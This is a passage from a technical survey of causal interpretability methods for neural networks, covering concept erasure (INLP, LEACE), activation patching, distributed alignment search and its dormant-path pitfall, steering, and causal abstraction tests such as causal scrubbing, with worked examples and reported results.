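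*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed only one per label, 12 to 45 in total. The table gives the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly.

| Edit | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
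|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many as mean projection or LEACE | 93.7–94.0 | 93.9–94.0 | 94.0–94.1 |

BERT still appears to use coarse part of speech, but the loss from removing it falls from 32 points in the original study to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original loss probably came from damage to other information. A repeat with INLP did not reproduce the original finding for the fine classes, since random removal now did more harm, but the more precise methods show a clear effect of 23 to 29 points. They also show an effect for dependency labels, which INLP could not separate from general damage. The fine classes now matter most, whereas dependency labels appeared to in the original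 table. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking the properties this way, because INLP removed a different share of the representation for each.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so nobody has repeated that test. The original result probably holds for the last layer, because INLP tends to remove more than the target property, and even that did not hurt the model's performance.

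A network can also rebuild a property after an erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *LEACE* therefore erases part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Another method with the same linear guarantee raised it to 3.24. The measured effect of removing all linear information about a property can thus depend heavily on the method.

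### Correlated properties

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* shows that amnesic probing can produce a false positive. The researchers trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences, using examples that either all contained a negation word such as "nobody" or all lacked one, so the classifier had no reason to use negation. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to erase negation, fitting the probes on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried, so someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation. The probes had also picked up features of contradiction, and INLP removed those too.

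LEACE does less needless damage, but it cannot avoid this problem. Suppose one unit is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and another is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the people are nurses, half are women, and the two units agree for 80% of people. After LEACE erases gender, the profession unit is 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses. LEACE's guarantee requires this change, because a linear predictor could otherwise guess gender from profession. A classifier that reads only the profession unit did not use gender before the erasure, but its confidence now varies with gender.

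Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the eraser on data in which the two properties are unrelated, but only for correlations they know about. They can also check that erasing the property doesn't change the output of a classifier known not to use it.

As with minimal pairs, a specific change in the output is better evidence than a fall in the score. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies models that read about objects in boxes and the removal of some of those objects. Probes could detect a "removed" signal, and the researchers projected it out at the object's name or at the box's label. Only the edit at the object's name made the models list the object as still in the box, and general damage would be unlikely to bring back that particular object.

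### What remains after linear erasure

Linear erasure methods can leave behind information that a non-linear predictor can recover. INLP lowered a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3% in Ravfogel and colleagues' word embeddings, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' non-linear probe reached 81.6% after mean projection.

Non-linear erasers face a similar trade-off. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces probe accuracy to near chance in some settings, and the fewer dimensions its method keeps, the harder the property is to recover. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the damage by keeping edited activations close to natural ones. Their method trains a non-linear probe and finds the direction that would most change its prediction. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar natural activations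 vary, moves the activation a small step along it, and repeats. Across language and image models, a version that starts with linear erasure hid properties better than the strongest earlier method when both were allowed the same loss of accuracy on other properties.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that such leftovers may not matter. A newly trained predictor shows what someone could retrain a model to use, whereas amnesic probing tests what the model uses with its current parameters. If the later layers do not use the non-linear trace of gender, leaving it in place does not invalidate the experiment. This is a good reply to the 85.0% result, though it does not show that the later layers make no use of the trace. It also does not explain the false positive for negation, where the classifier was frozen.

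### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measured how well several methods change one property of a representation without changing another. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT should choose "locks" over "lock". The methods had to change the grammatical number encoded for the subject, "boy", but not for the other noun, "keys". To judge the edits, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated.

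Completeness is how close the judging probe's prediction for the subject comes to the intended one. That is 50–50 after an erasure, or complete confidence in "plural" if the edit was meant to turn a singular into a plural. Selectivity is how little the prediction for the other noun changes. (The selectivity of probes, which compares real labels with random ones, is a different measure.) Reliability combines the two:

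reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear switch to the other value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
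| FGSM (non-linear switch to the other value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was both complete and selective. AlterRep came closest, although it uses the same probes as INLP and differs only in pushing the activation across each probe's boundary instead of onto it. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear switching was more reliable. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE.

The low completeness of erasure may partly reflect how it was measured. A singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English noun lacks number, so an erased state corresponds to no real sentence. The probes used to judge erasure were trained only on natural states, so their outputs on erased states may be arbitrary. *LIBERTy* (2026) avoids the problem by using LEACE only for properties that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease, and not for gender or occupation.

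### Editing a parse inside the network

Switching a property to another value also works for syntax. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) used ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The missing verb should be "were" if the man saw both the girl and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. The researchers trained a probe to predict each word's position in the parse tree, then adjusted BERT's activations in small steps until the probe's output matched one of the two parses. BERT's preferred verb changed accordingly, as it should if BERT uses the parse.

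Finding no change would be harder to interpret, because redundancy can hide the network's use of a property, as it can in ablation. If the probe uses one copy of the information and the later layers use another, the edit changes only the copy that the later layers don't use. Tucker and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. They estimated that the first half of each activation contained 2.7 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the parse tree, the second half 2.8, and the whole also 2.8, so the two halves contained mostly the same information.

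When a representation holds several copies of the same property, a dropout probe can be used to edit them all. Random parts of the probe's input are switched off during training, so it cannot depend on any one copy and learns to read all of them. An earlier study using ordinary probes had found no sign that a question-answering model used syntax, but edits based on dropout probes clearly changed the model's answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?"

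Editing in the correct parse also improved the model's answers to other questions that depended on grammar. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, since unintended damage from an edit seldom makes a network more accurate. But a dropout probe probably also picks up more features that are merely correlated with syntax, so it may avoid false negatives but produce more false positives.

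Even with dropout probes, the edits did not change the answers of two versions of BERT trained for natural language inference. Both answered "entailment" to every ambiguous test sentence. One had scored 99% on related sentences from HANS, so it may have used a rule that doesn't depend on parsing the sentence, or a form of syntax that the probes did not capture.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the mismatch between probe and network by not training a probe. To turn a singular into a plural, they move the activation in the direction that most raises the score of "are" relative to "is". On Llama-3-8B and a small Pythia model, this method was more reliable than earlier ones by Canby and colleagues' measure. It is useful for controlling a model, but the change of verb is weak evidence that the model uses the subject's number, because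 the edit was chosen to produce that verb.

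## Swapping activations between inputs

An activation swap, which many researchers call activation patching, replaces part of a network's state on one input with the corresponding part of its state on another input. For example, copying activations from a sentence with a plural subject can make the network represent a singular subject as plural. Erasing the information about grammatical number would instead leave a state that no sentence produces. The values copied in a swap come from a real input, although their combination with the rest of the state may not occur naturally.

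### A swap, step by step

Take two sentences that differ in one word:

- **Base.** "The man with the children ___ at us."
- **Source.** "The men with the children ___ at us."

The log odds of "wave" over "waves" are the logit of "wave" minus the logit of "waves". Suppose they are −4 for the base and +4 for the source, so the network prefers the correct verb by about 55 to 1 each time. The experimenter then does the following:

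1. Run the network on the source and save its activations at "men" in one layer.
2. Run it on the base, but replace the activations at "man" in that layer with the saved ones. The later layers run as usual.
3. Measure the new log odds.

If the new value is +2, the swap has recovered three quarters of the difference:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

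The network now gives "wave" about seven times the probability of "waves", although its input still contains "man". The quarter of the effect that the swap didn't reproduce may depend on activations that weren't swapped. For example, attention in earlier layers may already have copied the subject's number to later words.

A recovery of 1 is uninformative when the experiment's design guarantees it. This happens if the two sentences have the same number of words and the experimenter copies every position in a layer, because the later layers then receive exactly what they receive in the source run. Copying only some of the positions can give a recovery above 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied the states at two words of a film review in Pythia-410M and found a recovery of about 1.2.

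### Swaps in both directions

Researchers often call one input clean and the other corrupted. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose two parts of the state, p and q, are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one:

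| The output is 1 if | Clean p copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted p copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| p and q are both 1 | Output stays 0 | Output falls to 0 |
| p or q is 1 | Output rises to 1 | Output stays 1 |

p is necessary but not sufficient in the "and" network, and sufficient but not necessary in the "or" network, as with the earlier networks that output the smaller or the larger of two units. An experimenter who copied activations in only one direction would miss p in one of the two networks.

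The effects of these swaps have standard names in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes it takes. The total effect, 8 in the agreement example, is the change in output when the whole input changes. The indirect effect through a state, 6 in the same example, is the change when the input stays the same and only that state takes its source value. The direct effect is the change when the input switches to the source but the state keeps its base value.

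To find the direct effect, the experimenter copies the state at "man" into the run on "men". Suppose this lowers the log odds from +4 to +1. The direct effect is then 1 − (−4) = 5, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 11, more than the total effect of 8. This happens because some of the information can reach the output by either route, as in the "or" network. In the "and" network, both effects are 0 although the total effect is 1. Recoveries from different parts of a network therefore need not add up to 100%.

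*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* swapped activations in both directions in the vision transformer that counts objects. The clean image had two objects, and the corrupted image had one of them removed. In early layers, copying the removed object's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patch's activations into the clean run changed it from 2 to 1.

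The network also has an extra position from which it gives its final answer. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from this position with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the position's activations changed the answer only in the final layers. The paper suggests that attention is still adding information to this position in the middle layers, which would make an earlier swap ineffective.

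A swap can also move the answer in the right direction even though the copied state doesn't contain the exact answer. In one test, the clean image had three objects and the corrupted image had only one of them. The researchers copied the state of the shared object from the clean run into the corrupted run. In some middle layers, this raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

### Copying along one direction

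Like ablation, swapping whole activations or single units is too coarse when several properties share the same units. In the earlier example, the sum of two units gives the subject's number (2 for plural and −2 for singular), and their difference gives the tense (2 for past and −2 for present). A singular subject in the present tense produces activations (−2, 0), and a plural subject in the past tense produces (2, 0). Copying the first unit from the plural sentence into the singular one changes both number and tense, and copying the second changes nothing.

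The solution is to copy only the part of the state that lies along one direction, d, of length 1:

h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · d] d

When d points along (1, 1), the new state is (0, 2), which is the state for a plural subject in the present tense.

In a real network the right direction is unknown, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each pair of inputs, the researcher works out what the output should be if the chosen property alone took its source value. DAS then makes the swap, measures the probability the network assigns to that output, and adjusts the direction to raise this probability while keeping the network's parameters fixed. After training, the researcher tests the direction on new pairs, usually by measuring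 interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find properties that swaps of single units miss. But DAS is trained to find a direction along which swapping activations changes the output as intended, so finding one is weaker evidence than the same result from a swap that involves no training.

### A dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the search can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

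y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the network simply copies x to its output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is 0 on every input. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows swaps from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| What the experimenter copies | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
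| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines two units that have no effect when copied separately, yet copying along it works as well as copying the third unit. The two inputs differ in the first unit, so they also differ along the combined direction. Moving the state along that direction also changes the second unit, which affects the output.

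Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on which name comes first, and found no significant contribution from a feed-forward layer between those heads. Makelov's team used DAS to look for the order of the names in that layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

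The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the model switched to the other name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated it as the part that cannot affect three heads that copy the name.

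| What the experimenters copied | Preference lost | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

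Copying the entire feed-forward layer's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying one direction within them removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction activated a dormant path. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a direction can change the output even if the layer has learned nothing. In the residual stream, by contrast, the three swaps had similar effects.

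The same problem may explain why other researchers could edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing layers that did not seem to store the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction, so they can also work through a dormant path.

### Whether the dormant path is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even the third unit of the small network fails it. Part of that unit's direction is disconnected, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

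That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the third unit passes their test. But the combined direction also gives 5, because only one direction of the hidden state affects the output in this network. Their test therefore cannot distinguish a real path from a dormant one here, though it may do better in a layer where many directions affect later components.

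A deeper problem with the small network is that we can rotate the axes describing its hidden state so that the combined direction takes the place of the third unit, and the other two axes become a disconnected and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

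The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the GPT-2 numbers. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that switches 4.2% of the answers a failed search, not a misleading success. They note that a model could lose half of its preference for the correct name by going from 50.5% to 50.25%, without changing its answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the log odds by half is important. Both points are fair, but GPT-2 favors the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, so half of its preference is not trivial here.

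Swapping the whole feed-forward layer does not move the answer towards the other name, and this is the most useful evidence in the dispute. The layer might still contain two paths that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely. They expect to find such directions in every feed-forward layer between two components that pass information to each other, and each of those layers would need its own cancelling pair. Either way, the direction can be used to control the output, but the experiment does not show that the model normally sends information along it.

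### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

Swapping only a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical and related tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. The direction may isolate the property from interference, but Tanyel and Ayvaz offer another explanation.

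For a small enough change v in the state, the change in the output is approximately w · v, where w records how strongly the output responds to each number. To this first-order approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a change add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the source state differs from the base state by (1, 0), and w = (1, 5):

| What the experimenter copies | Change in the state | Change in the output |
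|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| Part along (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −2 |

The part along (1, 1) has three times the effect of the whole, so the rest must have an effect of −2. The two inputs have the same second number, but copying along (1, 1) changes it, and the output is very sensitive to that number. The remaining part moves the number back, so its negative effect does not require a second property that interferes with the first.

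When all pairs share the same w, the largest possible effect of one direction depends on θ, the angle between w and the average change in the state:

largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° in the state just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. The formula gives 3.3 for that angle. They could therefore predict the maximum before training any direction, usually to within a few per cent.

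To test whether the training objective caused the excess, they trained directions in this last state on up to 90 tasks in fourteen language models. Copying the whole state gives exactly the total effect. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, rewards a higher probability for the source answer, so it keeps favouring larger effects. With this objective, the directions' effects exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. The median effect ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect across models.

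The researchers then kept the same starting directions and changed only the objective, so that it penalised the squared difference between the direction's effect and the total effect for each pair. The effects of the resulting directions differed from the total effect by a median of 3%, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

One objection is that the pairs may differ in a second property that pushes the answer the other way. In some of the agreement tasks, for example, the noun changes along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated these tasks with pairs that differed only in number, and the excess was about the same. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

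In earlier layers, copying the whole state at one position may not produce the total effect, so the researchers had to measure its effect separately. The direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six smaller models. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Nearly all of that difference disappeared when the researchers held the later attention patterns at their values from the base run, so the direction had worked mostly by changing how much later positions attended to the verb.

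Using the total effect as the new objective's target did not solve the problem in these earlier layers, because each position normally produces only part of that effect. When the target was instead the measured effect of swapping the whole state, the learned effects came close to it. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but matching a target set in training is not evidence that the direction carries the property. In the three-unit network, for example, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

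Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole state alongside the effect of swapping along each learned direction. The comparison takes little compute and requires no training. It can show that a learned direction's effect is too large to be the network's own, but it can't confirm that the direction is the right one.

### States that no input produces

Both the dormant path and the inflated effects involve off-distribution states, which the network would not reach on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues show that swaps can easily create such states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found off-distribution states when they tested DAS,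 sparse autoencoders, and edits that add the average difference between two classes.

An unnatural state created by a swap can be harmless. Suppose two numbers in the state always rise together, so that (1, 1) and (5, 5) occur naturally but (5, 1) does not, and suppose the later layers use only the sign of the second number. Replacing the second number in (5, 5) with the one from (1, 1) creates the unnatural state (5, 1), but the sign is still positive, so the output does not change.

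An unnatural state harms a claim when it produces the expected answer by a route the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, and a layer of three units whose activations cannot fall below 0. The network answers "A" if the three activations sum to more than 0. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the state that feeds these units.

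| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First kind of B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second kind of B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the answer to "A" for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it does so only by activating unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A. The edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. When the researchers added a third class and a number representing context, the edited state produced the third class at context values too low to produce it naturally.

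Checking for units that become active only after an intervention would catch this example. Another remedy is to penalise DAS for creating states far from natural ones. For each swap, Grant and colleagues averaged natural states with the intended combination of properties and trained the alignment to bring the swapped state closer to that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the swapped states more natural without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, directions trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on classes outside the training data. However, a state close to natural ones can still activate an unused path.

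### Perfect probes and failed swaps

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used swaps to study how Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, picks up a task from five solved examples in its prompt. The tasks included putting a word in capitals and repeating it. At the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the final example, a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations at that position with the average from prompts for a different task. This did not make the model perform the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they changed.

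The probe's success may be less impressive than it looks, because an answer in capitals reveals the task. The failed swap is also weak evidence that the model ignores the position, because the other examples still indicated the original task. Setting the activation to zero at the one layer tested did not reduce accuracy either, which is what we would expect if the examples were redundant.

Swapping the layer 8 activations at all the example answers together made the model repeat words instead of capitalising them, or the reverse, in 94% of trials for this pair of tasks. Swapping activations at only the example inputs never worked. Swapping them at one to three answer positions had no effect, and swapping them at ten worked only 10% of the time. No single answer position was necessary for the change in task.

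This success was unusual. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang think that the copied states contain a template for the output instead of an abstract task. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented transfer between two otherwise identical tasks. For the pair that worked best, shuffling the copied positions still gave 55%, so part of the effect did not depend on their order.

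Results differed at the first token of the new question, where adding noise in the first half of the network reduced accuracy by 53–100%, but copying the token's state from another task never transferred that task. The position was necessary but not sufficient, like p in the "and" network. The noise also created unnatural states, so some of the drop in accuracy may have been unrelated to information about the task.

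### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying a value from another input:

h′ = h + αd

Because the experimenter chooses the strength, α, the resulting activation can fall outside the natural range. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so steering experiments need to be compared with adding random vectors of the same length.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, made this comparison on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Probes could recover the target property almost perfectly after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. But steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement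 had disappeared by step 16,000.

Xun describes the information as readable before it becomes causal, but most of these models never showed a causal effect. Even the five exceptions are weak evidence of one, since about two of 48 results would cross the threshold by chance. The results also don't show that the models did not use the information. By the end of training, the largest model's outputs separated right from wrong answers well, with a score of 0.91 where 0.5 is chance, so something inside it must have influenced the answer.

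The more likely problem is the edit's direction, because a probe learns which direction separates the activations, and this can be almost perpendicular to the direction that affects the output, as Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. The fixed size of the edit also makes the training steps hard to compare. In the largest model, the edit was about 26 times the typical natural activation along the probe's direction at step 1,000, but less than half of it at the end of training. Xun also found no effect at other strengths, so a weak edit is a less likely explanation for the later results.

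Researchers can also remove a direction and measure how the model's behavior changes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on images use what they learned from the images when reasoning about text. They computed the direction from Chameleon-7B's average image representation to its average text representation, then removed it while the model answered text-only questions. Accuracy on following navigation instructions through a described space fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

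None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks. But a random direction may carry much less of the activation, so the researchers also compared the real direction with random directions that accounted for the same amount of it. Removing the real direction lowered spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than logical accuracy, while removing the random ones produced no such difference on average. Removing the same direction from a related model trained only on text lowered spatial accuracy by only 2 points. These controls are good evidence that Chameleon uses something along this direction for spatial questions, though it need not resemble a mental picture.

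Zhang and colleagues call the result a double dissociation, but they did not find another direction whose removal impaired logic and spared spatial reasoning. The random-direction control partly compensates for this, because if the spatial task were simply more fragile, removing an equal amount of activation along random directions should also have impaired it more than logic.

They also studied two models that both interpret and generate images. Probes could recover spatial information from the representations used to interpret images, but removing the corresponding directions did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. Removing a single direction from the representations used to generate images did selectively damage it.

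Even a large steering effect is hard to interpret without a comparison with random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) steered a model along directions associated with different moral concerns, such as care and fairness. As the paper acknowledges, it did not test random directions, so amplifying or removing any stable direction might have produced similar changes. The largest effects also occurred at steering strengths that took the activations outside their natural range.

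## Testing a whole structure against the network

Erasing a property, swapping an activation or adding a direction usually tests one variable at a time. A structure also includes the relations between its variables, so showing that one part of the network matters does not show that the network computes the structure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and changing the activations that carry the second number changes the answer. This would happen whether the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, the last two and then the first, or all three at once. To distinguish these procedures, researchers work out what the results of many interventions would be under each one and compare them with what the network does.

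### Swapping a step of an algorithm

To add three numbers x, y and z, one algorithm computes P = x + y and outputs P + z, while another computes Q = y + z and outputs x + Q. They give the same answer on every input, so accuracy can't distinguish them. But replacing P with its value from another input generally gives a different output from replacing Q in the same way.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the source's value for P is 4 + 5 = 9, and putting it into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The source's value for Q is 5 + 7 = 12, and putting it into the base run gives 1 + 12 = 13. The table shows these predictions and others, and adds a second source.

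| Value copied into the run on (1, 2, 3) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (3, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 8 |
| x + y | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 13 | 13 |
| x + z | 13 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 16 | 15 |

The algorithm with P is supported only if some part of the network's state behaves as P does. Copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 12. For every other pair of inputs, copying the same part should give the source's x + y plus the base's z. The algorithm with Q is supported only if copying some part of the state gives 13 here and the source's y + z plus the base's x for every other pair. One pair is not enough, because an algorithm that starts with x + z would also give 13. With the source (3, 5, 7), these two algorithms give different answers.

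A part that passes the test for every pair may still not hold the sum. If the network still stores x and y separately, copying both of them also gives 12. The experimenter should therefore check whether copying some smaller part changes x alone, which would give 9. If it does, the network still stores x separately at that point, and passing the test for x + y is no evidence that it has done the addition.

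An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have the same effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that applying i to the network and then translating the result with τ gives the same values as applying ω(i) to the algorithm.

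*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not determine where the network holds each variable. Researchers therefore usually also require an alignment map, which assigns each variable its own part of the state. The parts may be groups of units, or groups of directions if the map first rotates the state.

### Partial matches

Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A low IIA does not rule the algorithm out, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong part of the network, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. A moderate IIA can also be very weak evidence for the algorithm. In a yes-or-no task, the algorithm may predict no change in the answer for half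 of the swaps, and a network whose answer never changes after a swap would then score 50%.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10. In each layer, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the alignment map, to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total. They could find all three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but x + y fitted better than the others, probably because GPT-2's attention doesn't reach later tokens, so x is available when the model processes y but z is not.

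The total had perfect IIA in every layer, but this is no more informative than full recovery after swapping a whole layer. Pîslar and colleagues call an algorithm with only this variable trivial because it explains none of the calculation.

They also ask whether an IIA of 70% would mean that the algorithm is right about most inputs or that it is a misleading description of all of them. To address this, they assign different inputs to different algorithms and leave the rest to the trivial one. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm they compared could explain more than about half of the inputs with a perfect IIA, but one combination of two explained 75%. Some of this gain comes from selection, because the procedure chooses inputs on which the swaps have already succeeded. It would be more convincing to find a rule for when the network uses each algorithm and test it on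 swaps not used to find it.

### Causal scrubbing

Testing variables one at a time can miss errors in how the variables fit together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a network should answer "yes" if either of the first two numbers in its input is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these replacements:

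- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3.
- B's activation cannot come from (8, 0, 4), because 0 is not above 3. It needs an input whose second number is.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The procedure works backwards from the output and draws new inputs for each branch, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

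Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check the overall count and the first symbol, a third checks the nesting, and these three carry the important information. Scores were scaled so that the intact network gets 100% and shuffled labels give 0%. The scrubbed network scored 88% when the hypothesis also specified how the pair of heads got their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so each added detail can lower the score.

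A popular explanation of induction heads did worse under this method. Induction heads continue repeated patterns by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". The simplest account of how they get their information recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more routes. Some of the increase was to be expected, since each extra route rules out some replacements.

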